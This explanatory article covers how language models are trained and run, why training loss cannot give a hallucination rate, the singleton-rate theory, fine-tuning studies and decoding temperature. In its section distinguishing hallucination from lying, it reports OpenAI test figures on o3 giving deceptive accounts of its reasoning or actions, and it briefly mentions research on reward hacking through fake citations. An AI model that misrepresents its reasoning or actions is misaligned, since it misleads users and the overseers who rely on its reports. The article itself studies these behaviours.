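# Training, Inference and the Measurement of Hallucination Rates in AI Systems

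## How a model is trained and how it is then used

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and continues it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. The program is fairly short. One model differs from another mostly in its weights, a very long list of numbers that the program multiplies and adds to turn input into output.

Such a model has a life in two phases. During training, developers run it over enormous amounts of text and adjust the weights after each batch so that its predictions improve. During inference, the finished model produces output for somebody: the program takes a question, computes an answer with the help of the weights, and leaves the weights as they were. (The word has little to do with drawing conclusions here. Engineers use it for any run of a trained model, including one that writes a limerick.)

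A hallucination is a plausible but false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. To find out how often a model hallucinates, someone has to run it and check its output. Training also produces numbers, but they measure something else. This section uses a person's birthday as an example throughout the process, because nobody can deduce a stranger's birthday from other facts about them.

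### How a birthday gets into the weights

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, built a set of experiments around facts like this. They invented a population of people, gave each one a name, a birthdate, a birthplace, an employer and a few other attributes, and generated short biographies from sentence templates. One of the sentences is "James Frida Zhu's life began on March 16, 2042." Training a model on it goes roughly like this:

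1. A small separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
2. The model takes the tokens up to "began on" and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one.
3. The training program looks up the token that really came next, "March", and computes the loss, a penalty that grows as the probability of the right token shrinks.
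4. An algorithm works out, for each weight, whether a slightly higher or slightly lower value would have reduced the loss, and moves the weight a tiny step that way.

The same thing happens at every position in the sentence, and in a great many other sentences at once. In symbols, the loss at one position is

$$\text{loss} = -\log p(\text{next token} \mid \text{all the tokens before it}).$$

Suppose the model has learned what dates look like but nothing about Zhu. It then gives "March" a probability of about 1/12, for a loss of 2.5 (using natural logarithms), and "16" a probability of about 1/31, for a loss of 3.4. The total loss for the day and month is 5.9. If further training raises both probabilities to 0.9, the total falls to 0.2. Training includes no check on whether the sentence is true, so the model would learn a wrong date from a biography in the same way.

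Real tokenizers split text less neatly than this example. *Date Fragments* (Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao, 2025) found that they often cut dates in odd places. For example, "20250312" becomes "202", "503" and "12", which puts the last digit of the year in the same token as the month. Heavy splitting was associated with accuracy drops of up to 10 points on uncommon dates. How much it matters seems to depend on the language. A later comparison, *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), found that the correlation between splitting and accuracy on date arithmetic was −0.97 in Hausa and only −0.17 in English.

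Zucchet and colleagues tracked a small model (44 million weights, excluding those that only encode tokens) as it learned facts about individual people. They measured the loss only on the tokens that state attributes, such as birthdates and employers. The loss changed in three phases. It first dropped quickly, as the model learned the general statistics of these attributes. It then stayed on a plateau, at the level an ideal predictor would reach if it knew the statistics of the whole population but nothing about any individual. The plateau's length grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the population. The loss fell again only after the plateau, as the model learned which date belonged to which name.

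Zucchet and colleagues adopt an account from earlier work of how a model recalls a fact such as "Zhu: March 16". One early layer combines the tokens of the name, later layers respond to the combined name somewhat like a lookup table, and a final step picks out the attribute the sentence calls for. The weights contain no row with the fact written out. The plateau seems to be when this route forms. When the researchers gave a new model the routing patterns of a trained one, the plateau disappeared.

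### Stages, checkpoints and release

Everything described so far is part of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text. Most of what the model can recall comes from this stage. The smaller models in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open-source models, were each trained on about 22 trillion tokens, mostly web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing.

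A pretrained model continues documents. If given a question, it may well add more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers typically start with supervised fine-tuning, which applies the same next-token loss as pretraining to example conversations. They may then train the model on pairs of answers in which people or another model preferred one answer to the other. The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and the training program adjusts the weights according to a reward. Many teams now add a stage called mid-training between pretraining and post-training.

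Each stage starts from the weights produced by the previous one. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. Most companies keep the intermediate checkpoints private, but some open projects publish all of them. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), for example, comes with checkpoints from six successive stages.

Some questions about training can be answered only with published checkpoints. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) tested whether post-training makes models invent more references. This requires comparing a model before and after post-training, so the main tests used open model families whose developers had released the pretrained checkpoint along with the later ones. Pretrained checkpoints are not available for commercial models, so the best the researchers could do was tie every request to a dated snapshot of the model. When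 a company retired a snapshot during the experiment, the researchers ran both versions and reported them separately.

To deploy a model, a company picks one checkpoint and runs it on its own servers or releases it as a file for others to download. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) lists what accumulates around a released model: a benchmark report, a red-team review (in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour), integration tests and sometimes an outside sign-off. All of these apply to one specific set of weights, so if the operator changes the weights, the test results, strictly speaking, describe a model that is no longer in service.

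### How the birthday comes out again

Suppose a user asks the trained model, "When was James Frida Zhu born?" The application combines the question with other text, such as the developer's instructions and the earlier conversation, and the tokenizer splits all of it into tokens. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, as it did in training, but now there is no right answer to compare with. The software picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats this until the model produces a marker that ends the answer. The program uses the weights at every step but never changes them, even when the user corrects an answer.

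If training strongly associated the name with the date, "March" gets nearly all the probability and the answer is correct. Otherwise, the probability is spread over many dates, and the software still picks one. The reader sees a specific date in both cases. An abstention, which is an answer such as "I don't know", is also a string of tokens, and it appears only if training has made it likely enough.

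In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, for the day and month of Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, as his birthday is in autumn. A tester who asked only once would have seen only one of these hallucinations.

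### An older and simpler case

Testing models on cases they have not seen is much older than chatbots. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), describes two stages for systems such as a classifier that sorts photographs into dogs and cats. In the training stage, an algorithm fits the model to labelled examples by minimising a loss. In the deployment stage, the model makes predictions on new, unlabelled examples. Developers usually test the model between the two stages. They hold back some of the labelled photographs, run the trained classifier on them, and count the mistakes. They do not test on the training photographs because a classifier can do very well on those simply by memorising them. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits from the 1990s, was already split into 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing.

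The classifier's error rate is easy to measure because every photograph has one correct label, the classifier must choose one of two labels, and comparing its choice with the correct label takes no judgement. Errors are harder to count for a language model, which can phrase a correct answer in many ways, include a false statement in a paragraph of true ones, or decline to answer.

A classifier that has learned anything useful should be able to recognise a cat in a new photograph, because the new photograph resembles the old ones. But a language model can't work out the birthday of a person who never appeared in its training text from the birthdays of other people. Asking for that birthday tests whether the model abstains, not how well it learned. To test learning, the tester needs a fact that was in the training text and a wording that was not. For each invented person, Zucchet and colleagues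 kept some sentence templates out of training and measured the loss on biographies written with those templates, so that they would not mistake memorising a sentence for knowing a fact.

### Where the two phases overlap

The description "training first, inference afterwards" is accurate enough for the weights of most models people use, but it leaves out several things that matter for measurement.

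Reinforcement learning includes inference, because the model answers practice questions much as it would answer a user. The training program scores the answers and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Hallucinations therefore occur during training too, and the model can learn them. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) examines models that write out a long chain of reasoning before the final answer. The reward usually depends on the final answer alone. In the paper's illustration, a model claims in its reasoning that Mount Everest is in Arizona, retracts the claim, and ends with the correct answer, "Mount Everest". Because the whole text earns the reward, the update makes all of it more likely, including the false claim about Arizona.

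To measure the effect, the researchers collected false statements from rewarded reasoning and turned each into a multiple-choice question with three plausible distractors. They put these questions to checkpoints saved before and after the model had produced the statement. Across six open models and two sets of questions, the rate at which models chose their own false statements rose by 4.83 points on average. For false statements from questions not used in training, the rise was 0.17 points. The rise was almost the same whether or not the model had taken the statement back.

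The rise is modest, and Atmakuru and Goyal point out that picking a false option from a list is not the same as producing it unprompted in an answer. They also found that the probability of generating the false statements rose after the update. I read the result as good evidence that the loop exists, but weak evidence about how much it adds to the false statements users see.

A model's answers can also change while its weights stay the same. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document released with that model, ChatGPT browses the web by default, while many requests from developers' own software run without browsing. The weights are the same in both settings, but with browsing the model can read a page that contains the answer. Stored memories work in a similar way. The application saves a note, such as the date of a sister's birthday, and adds it to later prompts.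 "Thinking" can also be a setting. In *Apertus 1.5* (2026), an open model family, a flag in the request turns it on without switching to a separate model. The configuration is everything besides the weights that shapes an answer, such as instructions, sampling settings, reasoning effort and tools.

Some products contain parts that keep learning after release. GPT-5 launched in August 2025 as a fast model, a slower reasoning model, and a router that decided which model handled each request. OpenAI wrote that the router was "continuously trained on real signals", including measured correctness and users' manual switches between models. The same question could therefore go to the fast model one month and the reasoning model the next, with a different chance of a false answer, even if neither model's weights had changed.

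Researchers are also working on models whose weights change during use, an approach usually called test-time training. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (2026), from ByteDance and Peking University, treats one block of numbers in certain layers as "fast weights" and updates them during inference. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) applies the idea to the user's prompt. Every token of the prompt is already known, so the program can train on predicting each next token and adjust a small set of weights before the answer begins. In the models that *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) covers, the fast weights apply only to a single input and the main weights stay fixed, so the fast weights are closer to a working memory than to a second round of training. Other methods make lasting changes. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey that counted 87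 papers in this area, mentions a periodic "sleep" phase that moves recent experience into the long-term weights, and concludes that the split between training and inference is gradually being replaced by a range of update speeds.

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) describes most of today's AI systems as static after deployment, although the paper is about updating weights during use, a practice that may become more common. Operators have a reason to keep a model fixed, because the test results they have accumulated apply to a particular checkpoint. If a model's weights kept changing, a hallucination rate would have to be reported with the date and time it was measured.

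### Hallucination, confabulation and lying

The word "hallucination" came into the field through machine translation. According to Brunello (2026), in *Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, researchers used it for output that read fluently in the target language but was unfaithful to the source sentence. It is now used for almost any confident error. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, use it for "confident, plausible falsehoods". The error has to be plausible, so a spelling mistake would not count. When they asked three popular chatbots what PGGB stands for, one answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", another a closed-end investment fund, and the third "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, but each was a plausible meaning for the abbreviation.

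NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) uses "confabulation" rather than "hallucination", and notes the complaint that "hallucination" attributes human characteristics to software. It defines the term broadly, to cover false content, output that departs from the prompt or other input, and output that contradicts the model's earlier statements in the same exchange. Some researchers use "confabulation" more narrowly, for arbitrary answers that change from one run to the next, as in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*. The three birthdays from DeepSeek-V3 fit both senses, but a wrong date repeated on every run would fit only NIST's.

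Two kinds of hallucination need separate treatment because checking them takes different evidence. The first is a false statement about the world, such as Brunello's example that Yuri Gagarin was the first person to land on the Moon. The second is a statement that contradicts material the model was given, such as an answer that the Eiffel Tower is 1,083 metres tall when the document provided gives the height as 330 metres (1,083 feet). Researchers call the first a problem of factuality and the second a problem of faithfulness.

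An answer can be faithful to a document and still be factually wrong. Suppose a user uploads a staff list with a misprinted birthday and asks when a colleague was born. A model that repeats the misprint is faithful to the document but gives the wrong date. If it instead gives the true date, which it learned in training, the answer is correct but contradicts the document. Whether either answer counts as a hallucination depends on whether the tester is measuring faithfulness to the document or factual accuracy.

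The literature also distinguishes "intrinsic" from "extrinsic" hallucinations, but definitions of "extrinsic" differ. Kalai and colleagues and Brunello both use "intrinsic" for output that contradicts the supplied text. Kalai and colleagues include miscounting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", since the prompt itself contains the answer. They use "extrinsic" for output that conflicts with the training data or with reality, whereas Brunello uses it for a statement that the supplied text neither supports nor rules out, and which can therefore be true.

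Neither kind of hallucination amounts to lying. A liar says something while believing the opposite, but a model can produce a wrong birthday token by token without any such belief. OpenAI tracks deception separately, as answers that misrepresent the model's internal reasoning or the actions it took. The two categories can overlap. In one test, OpenAI removed the images from a set of questions about images. Its older reasoning model, o3, gave answers that counted as deceptive 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the GPT-5 reasoning model. A description of a missing picture is also unsupported, so it could count as a hallucination too. A grader can identify a hallucination by checking the answer against the facts or the supplied document, but identifying deception also requires the model's reasoning or a record of what it did, and people outside the company often have neither.

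## Why training figures do not give a hallucination rate

Training produces a precise loss at every step, but the loss measures how well a model predicts text, not how often it hallucinates. To measure the hallucination rate, developers need to run the finished model on thousands of questions. They still watch the loss closely during training, because a model that predicts text better usually gets more facts right.

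### What the average hides

The reported loss is an average over all tokens. Commas, articles and the second halves of long words count as much as the digits of a date. Take an answer of 200 tokens in which three tokens state a date (the day, the month and the year). At one checkpoint, the model gives the right token a probability of 0.9 at each of these three positions. At another it gives only 0.5, and nothing else differs. The second checkpoint's average loss is higher by

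$$\frac{3 \times (\ln 0.9 - \ln 0.5)}{200} = \frac{3 \times 0.588}{200} \approx 0.009.$$

A difference of less than 0.01 is easy to overlook on a training chart, but the chance that the model writes the whole date correctly falls from 0.9³, or 73%, to 0.5³, or 12.5%. If the probability of the right token also rose from 0.90 to 0.91 at the other 197 positions, the second checkpoint would have the lower loss and still get most dates wrong.

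Scoring only the tokens that state facts, as Zucchet and colleagues did with their invented biographies, gives a much more useful figure, but it still doesn't count false answers. Suppose two models have no information about a person's birthday. One spreads its probability evenly over the 365 days, for a loss of 5.9. The other puts 99% on a single wrong day and spreads the rest evenly, for a loss of 10.5. If both models answer, both are wrong more than 99% of the time, so the difference in loss mainly reflects their confidence rather than how often they are wrong.

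The first of these two models has the lowest loss possible for a model without the fact. Training on the loss therefore favors spreading probability over plausible dates, and when the software picks one of those dates, the result is a hallucination.

### Why pretraining produces errors even from true text

Kalai and colleagues turned this observation into a theorem in their 2026 *Nature* paper. They show that pretraining pushes a model towards certain kinds of error even if every statement in the training data is true. The proof compares generating statements with judging them.

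Imagine a test called "is it valid?". Half of its items are valid statements, drawn in the proportions in which they occur in the training data. The other half are plausible errors, picked at random. A language model can take this test without any extra training. The examiner looks up the probability the model gives to each statement and labels the statement valid if the probability exceeds a threshold. If there are $|E|$ possible errors and $|V|$ possible valid statements, the threshold is $1/|E|$, and the theorem is

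$$\text{error rate} \;\geq\; 2 \times \text{misclassification rate} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta.$$

The error rate on the left is the probability that the model generates something false. The misclassification rate is its share of mistakes on the test. The factor of 2 and the two corrections come from the two kinds of mistake the model can make on the test:

- It can rate a false statement above the threshold. Each false statement makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, but a model that rates it above $1/|E|$ also generates it with at least that probability. It therefore produces the falsehood at least twice as often as the falsehood appears on the test.
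- It can rate a valid statement below the threshold. If the model puts about as much total probability below the threshold as the training distribution does, that probability has to go to some statement or other. Valid statements down there can absorb at most $|V|/|E|$ of it, since each gets no more than $1/|E|$. The rest goes to errors.

The second case depends on the condition after "if", and $\delta$ measures how far the model departs from that condition. $\delta$ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and the total the training distribution gives them. A small gap is a weak form of calibration, which is the agreement between the probabilities a model gives to statements and how often those statements are true.

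Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small. Kalai and colleagues show that $\delta$ is the slope of the loss as all the probabilities above the threshold are scaled by a common factor. If the slope is not zero, a small rescaling would lower the loss, so a model that has settled at a minimum of the loss should have little of this miscalibration.

A small $\delta$ does not show that a model is accurate. A model that gives every plausible statement the same probability has a $\delta$ of zero and is wrong almost all the time. A developer can estimate $\delta$ without checking any facts, by comparing how many training samples and how many of the model's outputs exceed the threshold. Estimating the misclassification rate, however, requires knowing which statements are true.

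The theorem also allows a badly calibrated model to avoid errors. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, and it is badly calibrated unless the training text contains only abstentions. Kalai and colleagues accept this, writing that a well-aligned assistant should be poorly calibrated in their sense. Their bound describes the pretrained model. Post-training changes the probabilities, so $\delta$ may be large, and the bound may then permit any error rate.

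### Facts that appear only once

The misclassification rate is small for spelling, because spelling follows patterns. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues estimate it from the training data using the singleton rate. This is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples, $N$.

The idea goes back to Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good. If a collector has caught 100 butterflies, and 20 of them are the only one of their species in the net, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 20%. Likewise, if 20% of the examples in a training set are birthdays that appear once, about 20% of future birthday questions drawn from the same source will be about people who are not in the training set.

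For those people, nothing in the training data depends on the right answer. The proof by Kalai and colleagues exploits this by imagining that somebody draws the unseen birthdays at random after training has finished. However the model has labelled the possible dates by then, it can expect to misclassify half of the test items about these people. Twice one half is one, so the expected error rate is about equal to the share of unseen questions. With all the corrections, the theorem is that, with a probability of at least 99%,

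$$\text{error rate} \;\geq\; sr \;-\; \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} \;-\; \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} \;-\; \delta.$$

Here $sr$ is the singleton rate and $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$, which is 364 for a birthday. The 2 stands for the two valid responses to each question, the right date and an abstention. The term with $\sqrt{N}$ allows for the chance that a small sample gives a misleading singleton rate.

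That term determines whether the bound is useful. Suppose the singleton rate is 20% and the model is perfectly calibrated, so that $\delta = 0$. The second term is then half a percentage point. With 10,000 training examples, the luck term is 0.90, so the right-hand side is negative and the theorem rules out nothing. The bound becomes positive at roughly 330,000 examples. With a million, the luck term falls to 0.118, and the model must be wrong on at least 7.7% of questions. With 100 million, that minimum rises to 18.0%, close to the rule of thumb in the paper's main text that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of them.

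Kalai and colleagues also describe a learner that comes close to this minimum. It memorises every answer it has seen, chooses among the possible answers with equal probability when it hasn't seen one, and abstains exactly as often as abstentions appear in the training data. With 100 million examples and the same 20% singleton rate, its error rate is at most 20.1%. No real model has such a memory, so real models can err far more often. The singleton rate sets a minimum error rate for pretrained models but does not determine how far above it a particular model lies.

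The theorem holds under fairly strict assumptions:

- The training data contains no errors.
- The right answers are random and independent of one another, so knowing one birthday is no help with the next.
- There is a single way to write each answer.
- The training examples are questions with answers, and later questions come from the same distribution as those in training.

Kalai and colleagues call the last assumption unrealistic, but argue that the error rate would probably be higher if it were false or if the data contained errors. They may well be right, but because the assumption is unrealistic, nobody can calculate a hallucination rate for the questions users will ask just by counting the facts that occur once in a web crawl.

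Some hallucinations are unrelated to rare facts. Authors mention a published work in many places, such as their web pages, CVs and later papers, so references should have a low singleton rate, but models have still invented them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model may represent titles poorly, and that a simple database would do better. Their clearest example of a model that cannot represent a pattern is the trigram model, used in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from only the previous two. Suppose it has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of…" and the same sentence beginning with "He". The previous two words are "out of" both times, so it can't choose between "her mind" and "his mind". It must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on.

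### Following facts through training

Experiments that track facts through training also show that training scores do not give the rate of false answers. Zucchet and colleagues trained a model on invented biographies, by default of 64,000 people. To check for hallucinations, they also wrote biographies of 16,000 people who never appeared in training, and measured the model's loss on the attributes of both groups.

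Shortly after the plateau described earlier ended for the people in the training set, the loss on the strangers rose above the plateau level, when it should have stayed there. The model had started to make confident predictions about people who were not in its training data. Its loss on the people in the training set was falling at the same time, so a developer who watched only that loss would have seen steady improvement.

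In the second part of their experiment, which resembles a company teaching a finished model new facts, Zucchet and colleagues continued training on biographies of new people. Within a few hundred steps, the model had lost much of its accuracy on the original population and learned very little about the new people. Mixing in old biographies reduced the loss but did not prevent the initial drop. In a related test, they fine-tuned a model on people who had appeared only rarely in its earlier training data, and accuracy on that group rose from about 50% to nearly 70% without the collapse.

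Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, found a similar pattern in a real model a year earlier. They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model that newer ones have since replaced, and closed-book questions, which a model must answer from its weights without search or documents. The experiment had three steps.

1. They asked the pretrained model each question with 10 different prompts. For each prompt they took its most likely answer and 16 random samples. If none of these answers was right, they labelled the fact Unknown. About 36% of the facts fell into this group. They sorted the rest into three grades, from HighlyKnown, where the most likely answer was right every time, down to WeaklyKnown, where only random samples were ever right.
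2. They fine-tuned copies of the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of Unknown facts.
3. They tested each copy on questions that were not in the fine-tuning data, once at the point of best performance on a development set (after 5 to 10 passes through the data) and again after 50 passes.

The model learned Unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and they did little harm while it had learned only a few of them. A copy fine-tuned entirely on Unknown facts scored 37.5% on the test questions at the early stopping point and 25.8% after 50 passes. Its accuracy on HighlyKnown questions fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. By then its accuracy on the training examples was 100%, even though it got many questions wrong that it used to answer correctly.

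The cause is still under study. One possible explanation, cited in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), is that after a model learns a new fact, the words of the answer become more likely even in unrelated contexts.

Both experiments study training, but neither team got its results from the training run's own record. Gekhman and colleagues counted wrong answers from fine-tuned checkpoints. Zucchet and colleagues tested saved checkpoints on biographies the model had not seen. In their main experiment, this testing took 154 hours of computing, compared with 78 hours for the training itself. They would have preferred to ask the model questions directly, but a pretrained model needs fine-tuning before it can handle a question-and-answer format, and fine-tuning every checkpoint would have taken too much computing. They describe accuracy on attribute tokens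 as a proxy for how accurately a question-answering version of the model would answer.

### What a hallucination rate belongs to

It helps to write down what a tester estimates. If the tester counts hallucinations as a share of all answers, the rate is

$$\text{rate} = \sum_{q} w(q) \sum_{a} P(a \mid q, \text{weights}, \text{configuration}) \times h(q, a).$$

In this formula, $w(q)$ is question $q$'s share of the test, $P$ is the probability that the system gives answer $a$, and $h(q,a)$ is 1 if the grader (the person or model that judges the answers) counts the answer as a hallucination and 0 otherwise. Training fixes the model's weights but not the questions, the configuration or the grader, and changing any of these can change the rate.

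The choice of questions alone can move the rate across almost its whole range. Gekhman and colleagues also fine-tuned a copy of PaLM 2-S on a natural mix of known and unknown facts. At the early stopping point, it answered 98.0% of the HighlyKnown test questions correctly and 1.8% of the Unknown ones. The gap is partly expected, because the researchers used the pretrained model's own answers to define the groups. Even so, a tester could report an error rate of 2% or 98% for the same weights, depending on which group the questions came from.

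Errors also depend on configuration. When Kalai and colleagues changed only the prompt, GPT-5-mini's error rate on the same factual questions rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. Chance also affects whether a model answers correctly. In *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations* (2026), small open models gave wrong answers 66% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. The analysis included only prompts that a model had answered correctly at least once, so its weights were sufficient to produce the right answer.

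Gekhman and colleagues accepted an answer only if it matched the reference text exactly. A more lenient grader who accepts "New York City" for "New York" would record fewer errors from the same outputs. The measured rate also depends on the task. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested fine-tuned models by asking them to complete a sentence about a named person and by letting them write biographies freely. They warn that a model can do well on one test and badly on the other.

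If a company fixes the questions, the configuration and the grader in advance, the weights determine the hallucination rate, at least in principle. But the only general way to find out what a particular set of weights will produce is to run the model on the questions, which is inference. The rate can be found without inference only if there is a reliable way to predict it from the training data or from signals inside the model.

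### Can the training data predict the rate?

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) makes a serious case, based on the singleton theory, that simple statistics of the training data can be used to estimate the hallucination rate if the model is well enough calibrated.

Models recall a fact more reliably when it appears often in their training data. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) followed facts across six pretraining checkpoints and found that this pattern appeared early and grew stronger. In *NanoKnow* (2026), a small open model called nanochat was more than twice as accurate on questions whose answers occurred often in its training data as on questions whose answers were rare. Frequency mattered less when the researchers supplied a relevant passage with the question, so frequency alone would not predict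 the accuracy of a product that looks things up.

The most ambitious attempt is *Predicting Large Language Model Capabilities on Closed-Book QA Tasks* (2025). Its researchers spent $560,000 training three models, with 1.6, 7 and 13 billion weights, on data they had assembled themselves. They then searched 2.3 billion paragraphs of that data for 12,468 facts, such as the location of a company's headquarters. For each fact they counted how often the subject $s$ and the answer $o$ appeared, separately and together, and computed

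$$I(s,o) = P(s,o)\,\log\frac{P(s,o)}{P(s)\,P(o)}.$$

The score rises the more often the two appear together and falls the more often each appears overall. The researchers argue that Apple's headquarters are harder to recall than NVIDIA's because "Apple" appears in so many other contexts. They took the logarithm of this score, rescaled it to between 0 and 1, and adjusted it for model size.

The adjusted score explained 84% to 86% of the variation in accuracy across the three models and a smaller open one, compared with 68% to 75% for a count of how often subject and answer appeared together. A developer could use the score to decide which facts need more coverage before paying for a training run.

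The method has three weaknesses as a substitute for measuring hallucinations. First, those percentages describe averages over groups of facts with similar scores. For individual facts, the squared errors imply that a typical prediction misses the true accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. Second, the experiment used pretrained models completing sentences, so the method predicts how often they produce the right answer. An assistant that has learned to abstain can have many fewer hallucinations at the same accuracy. Third, the method still depends on the kind of measurement it is supposed to replace, because the researchers fitted the prediction equation to 400 observed answers for each fact, or about five million per model.

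A fitted equation may not carry over to other questions, either. Gekhman and colleagues fitted one that predicted test accuracy from the shares of known and unknown fine-tuning examples the model had learned. It explained 86% of the variation and predicted that learning a dataset made up entirely of unknown facts would lower accuracy by 8.3 points. When they refitted it on seven other kinds of fact, the loss was 3.0 points. Accuracy still fell, but the first equation would have overestimated the loss nearly threefold.

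Miao and Kearns directly tested the singleton rate, which they call the monofact rate. They first trained simple word-pair models on 10,000 statements about films and had each model generate 10,000 new ones. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. The relationship was nearly linear, with about half the slope that the simple rule suggests. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which rose along with the singleton rate.

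Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four small language models on invented biographies. In one run with T5-small, 27.65% of the facts appeared once. Late in training they began repeating 5% of the examples ten times each, which made the model overconfident about those examples. Hallucinations fell by roughly 40%, although the dataset's singleton rate had not changed. With two GPT-2 models, repeating examples late in training increased hallucinations, while repeating them early reduced them. Miao and Kearns considered deriving exact coefficients for the singleton rate and miscalibration, but settled for the general direction of the effects because the values varied so much between models and datasets.

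Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, try to predict hallucination from the model's behaviour. They use its "innovation rate", the probability that it produces a statement absent from its training data. Under assumptions similar to those of the earlier theory, they prove that a model with any innovation almost certainly hallucinates, whether or not it is calibrated, and that more training data alone cannot prevent this. In a small experiment on customer reviews, the innovation rate of simple word-sequence models closely tracked the hallucination rate measured by each of five judges, one human and four language models.

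In Das and Srivastava's experiment, "hallucination" meant a text that the judge didn't accept as a review, which is different from a factual error such as a false date. They say it is unclear whether the relationship holds for modern models. Many of the new sentences an assistant writes are true. The experiment also estimated the innovation rate by generating text and checking how much of it was new, so even this predictor requires running the model.

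Evidence from current commercial models is thinner because outsiders can't see the training data. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) examined models that assign codes from SNOMED CT, a large catalogue of medical concepts, to phrases in clinical text. It compared how often each concept occurred in 100,000 hospital discharge summaries with how often the models invented a code for it, and found almost no correlation (−0.04). This is weak evidence against the role of training frequency, because discharge summaries may be a poor guide to what the models saw in training. It is better evidence that an outsider's substitute for the training data can fail to predict how often models hallucinate.

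*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) uses patterns in a model's internal numbers to estimate how often a term occurred in the training data, which may help when that data is secret. The method carries over to some extent from one model to another. Deriving a hallucination rate this way would require estimating frequency from the internal numbers, accuracy from frequency, and false answers from accuracy, with some error at each step.

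Other internal signals relate more directly to hallucination. Zucchet and colleagues found that their model was less confident about people it had not learned about than about those it had, even while it was hallucinating about the unfamiliar people. They conclude that such signals can detect hallucinations to some extent. But the signal appears only when the model processes a particular name, so a tester still has to choose the questions and run the model on them. Someone also has to decide how low the confidence must be before an answer counts as a likely hallucination, which requires comparing confidence levels with answers whose truth is known.

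Some tests report calibration error, which compares a model's stated confidence with how often it is right, but this score can also mislead. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero, though every answer is a hallucination. A model that is always right but always states 0% confidence never hallucinates, yet it has the worst possible score.

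Predictions from training data and internal signals are most useful for finding where errors are likely to cluster, for example among people whose birthdays each appear only once in the training data, in an obituary. A tester can then ask more questions about those cases. To measure the rate, the tester needs to check a sample of answers from the system as people will use it, and to check a new sample whenever post-training changes the weights.

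## What happens to an error while an answer is generated

A model with fixed weights can answer a question correctly for one user and incorrectly for the next. The weights determine how probable each token is, but the software picks the token, and each pick becomes part of the input for the next. A wrong pick puts an error into the answer and changes the probabilities of the tokens that follow.

### Picking a token

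Suppose a user asks for the birth month of James Frida Zhu, the invented person from the first section, who was born in March. A partly trained model reaches the point where the month comes next and gives "May" a probability of 0.5, "March" 0.3 and "June" 0.2. (A real model spreads its probability over its whole vocabulary, but three tokens are enough here.)

The software can always choose the most likely token, a method called greedy decoding. It then writes "May" every time, which is wrong. It can also draw a token at random according to the probabilities, and then it writes "March" 30% of the time. Both methods use the same weights, and neither checks facts.

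Most software also allows something in between, through a setting known as the temperature. The model's direct output is a score $z_i$ for each token, and the software turns the scores into probabilities with

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

where $T$ is the temperature. At $T = 1$ the formula gives the model's own probabilities, which are the ones in the example. A lower temperature shifts probability towards the leading tokens, and as $T$ approaches 0 the result approaches greedy decoding.

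A shortcut for working this out by hand is to raise each of the original probabilities to the power $1/T$ and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. At $T = 0.5$ this means squaring the probabilities, which gives 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, so the chance of "March" falls to 0.09/0.38, or 24%. At $T = 2$ it means taking square roots, and the chance of "March" rises to 32%.

A high temperature looks better here only because the right month has the second-highest probability. If "May" had been right, greedy decoding would have been correct every time and random drawing only half the time. Suppose a test has many questions like this one and the model is well calibrated, meaning that its answers are right as often as their probabilities imply. Greedy decoding then gets 50% of the questions right, while drawing at $T = 1$ gets 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2², or 38%. A low temperature should therefore help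 on average, but the remaining errors will be the same on every run.

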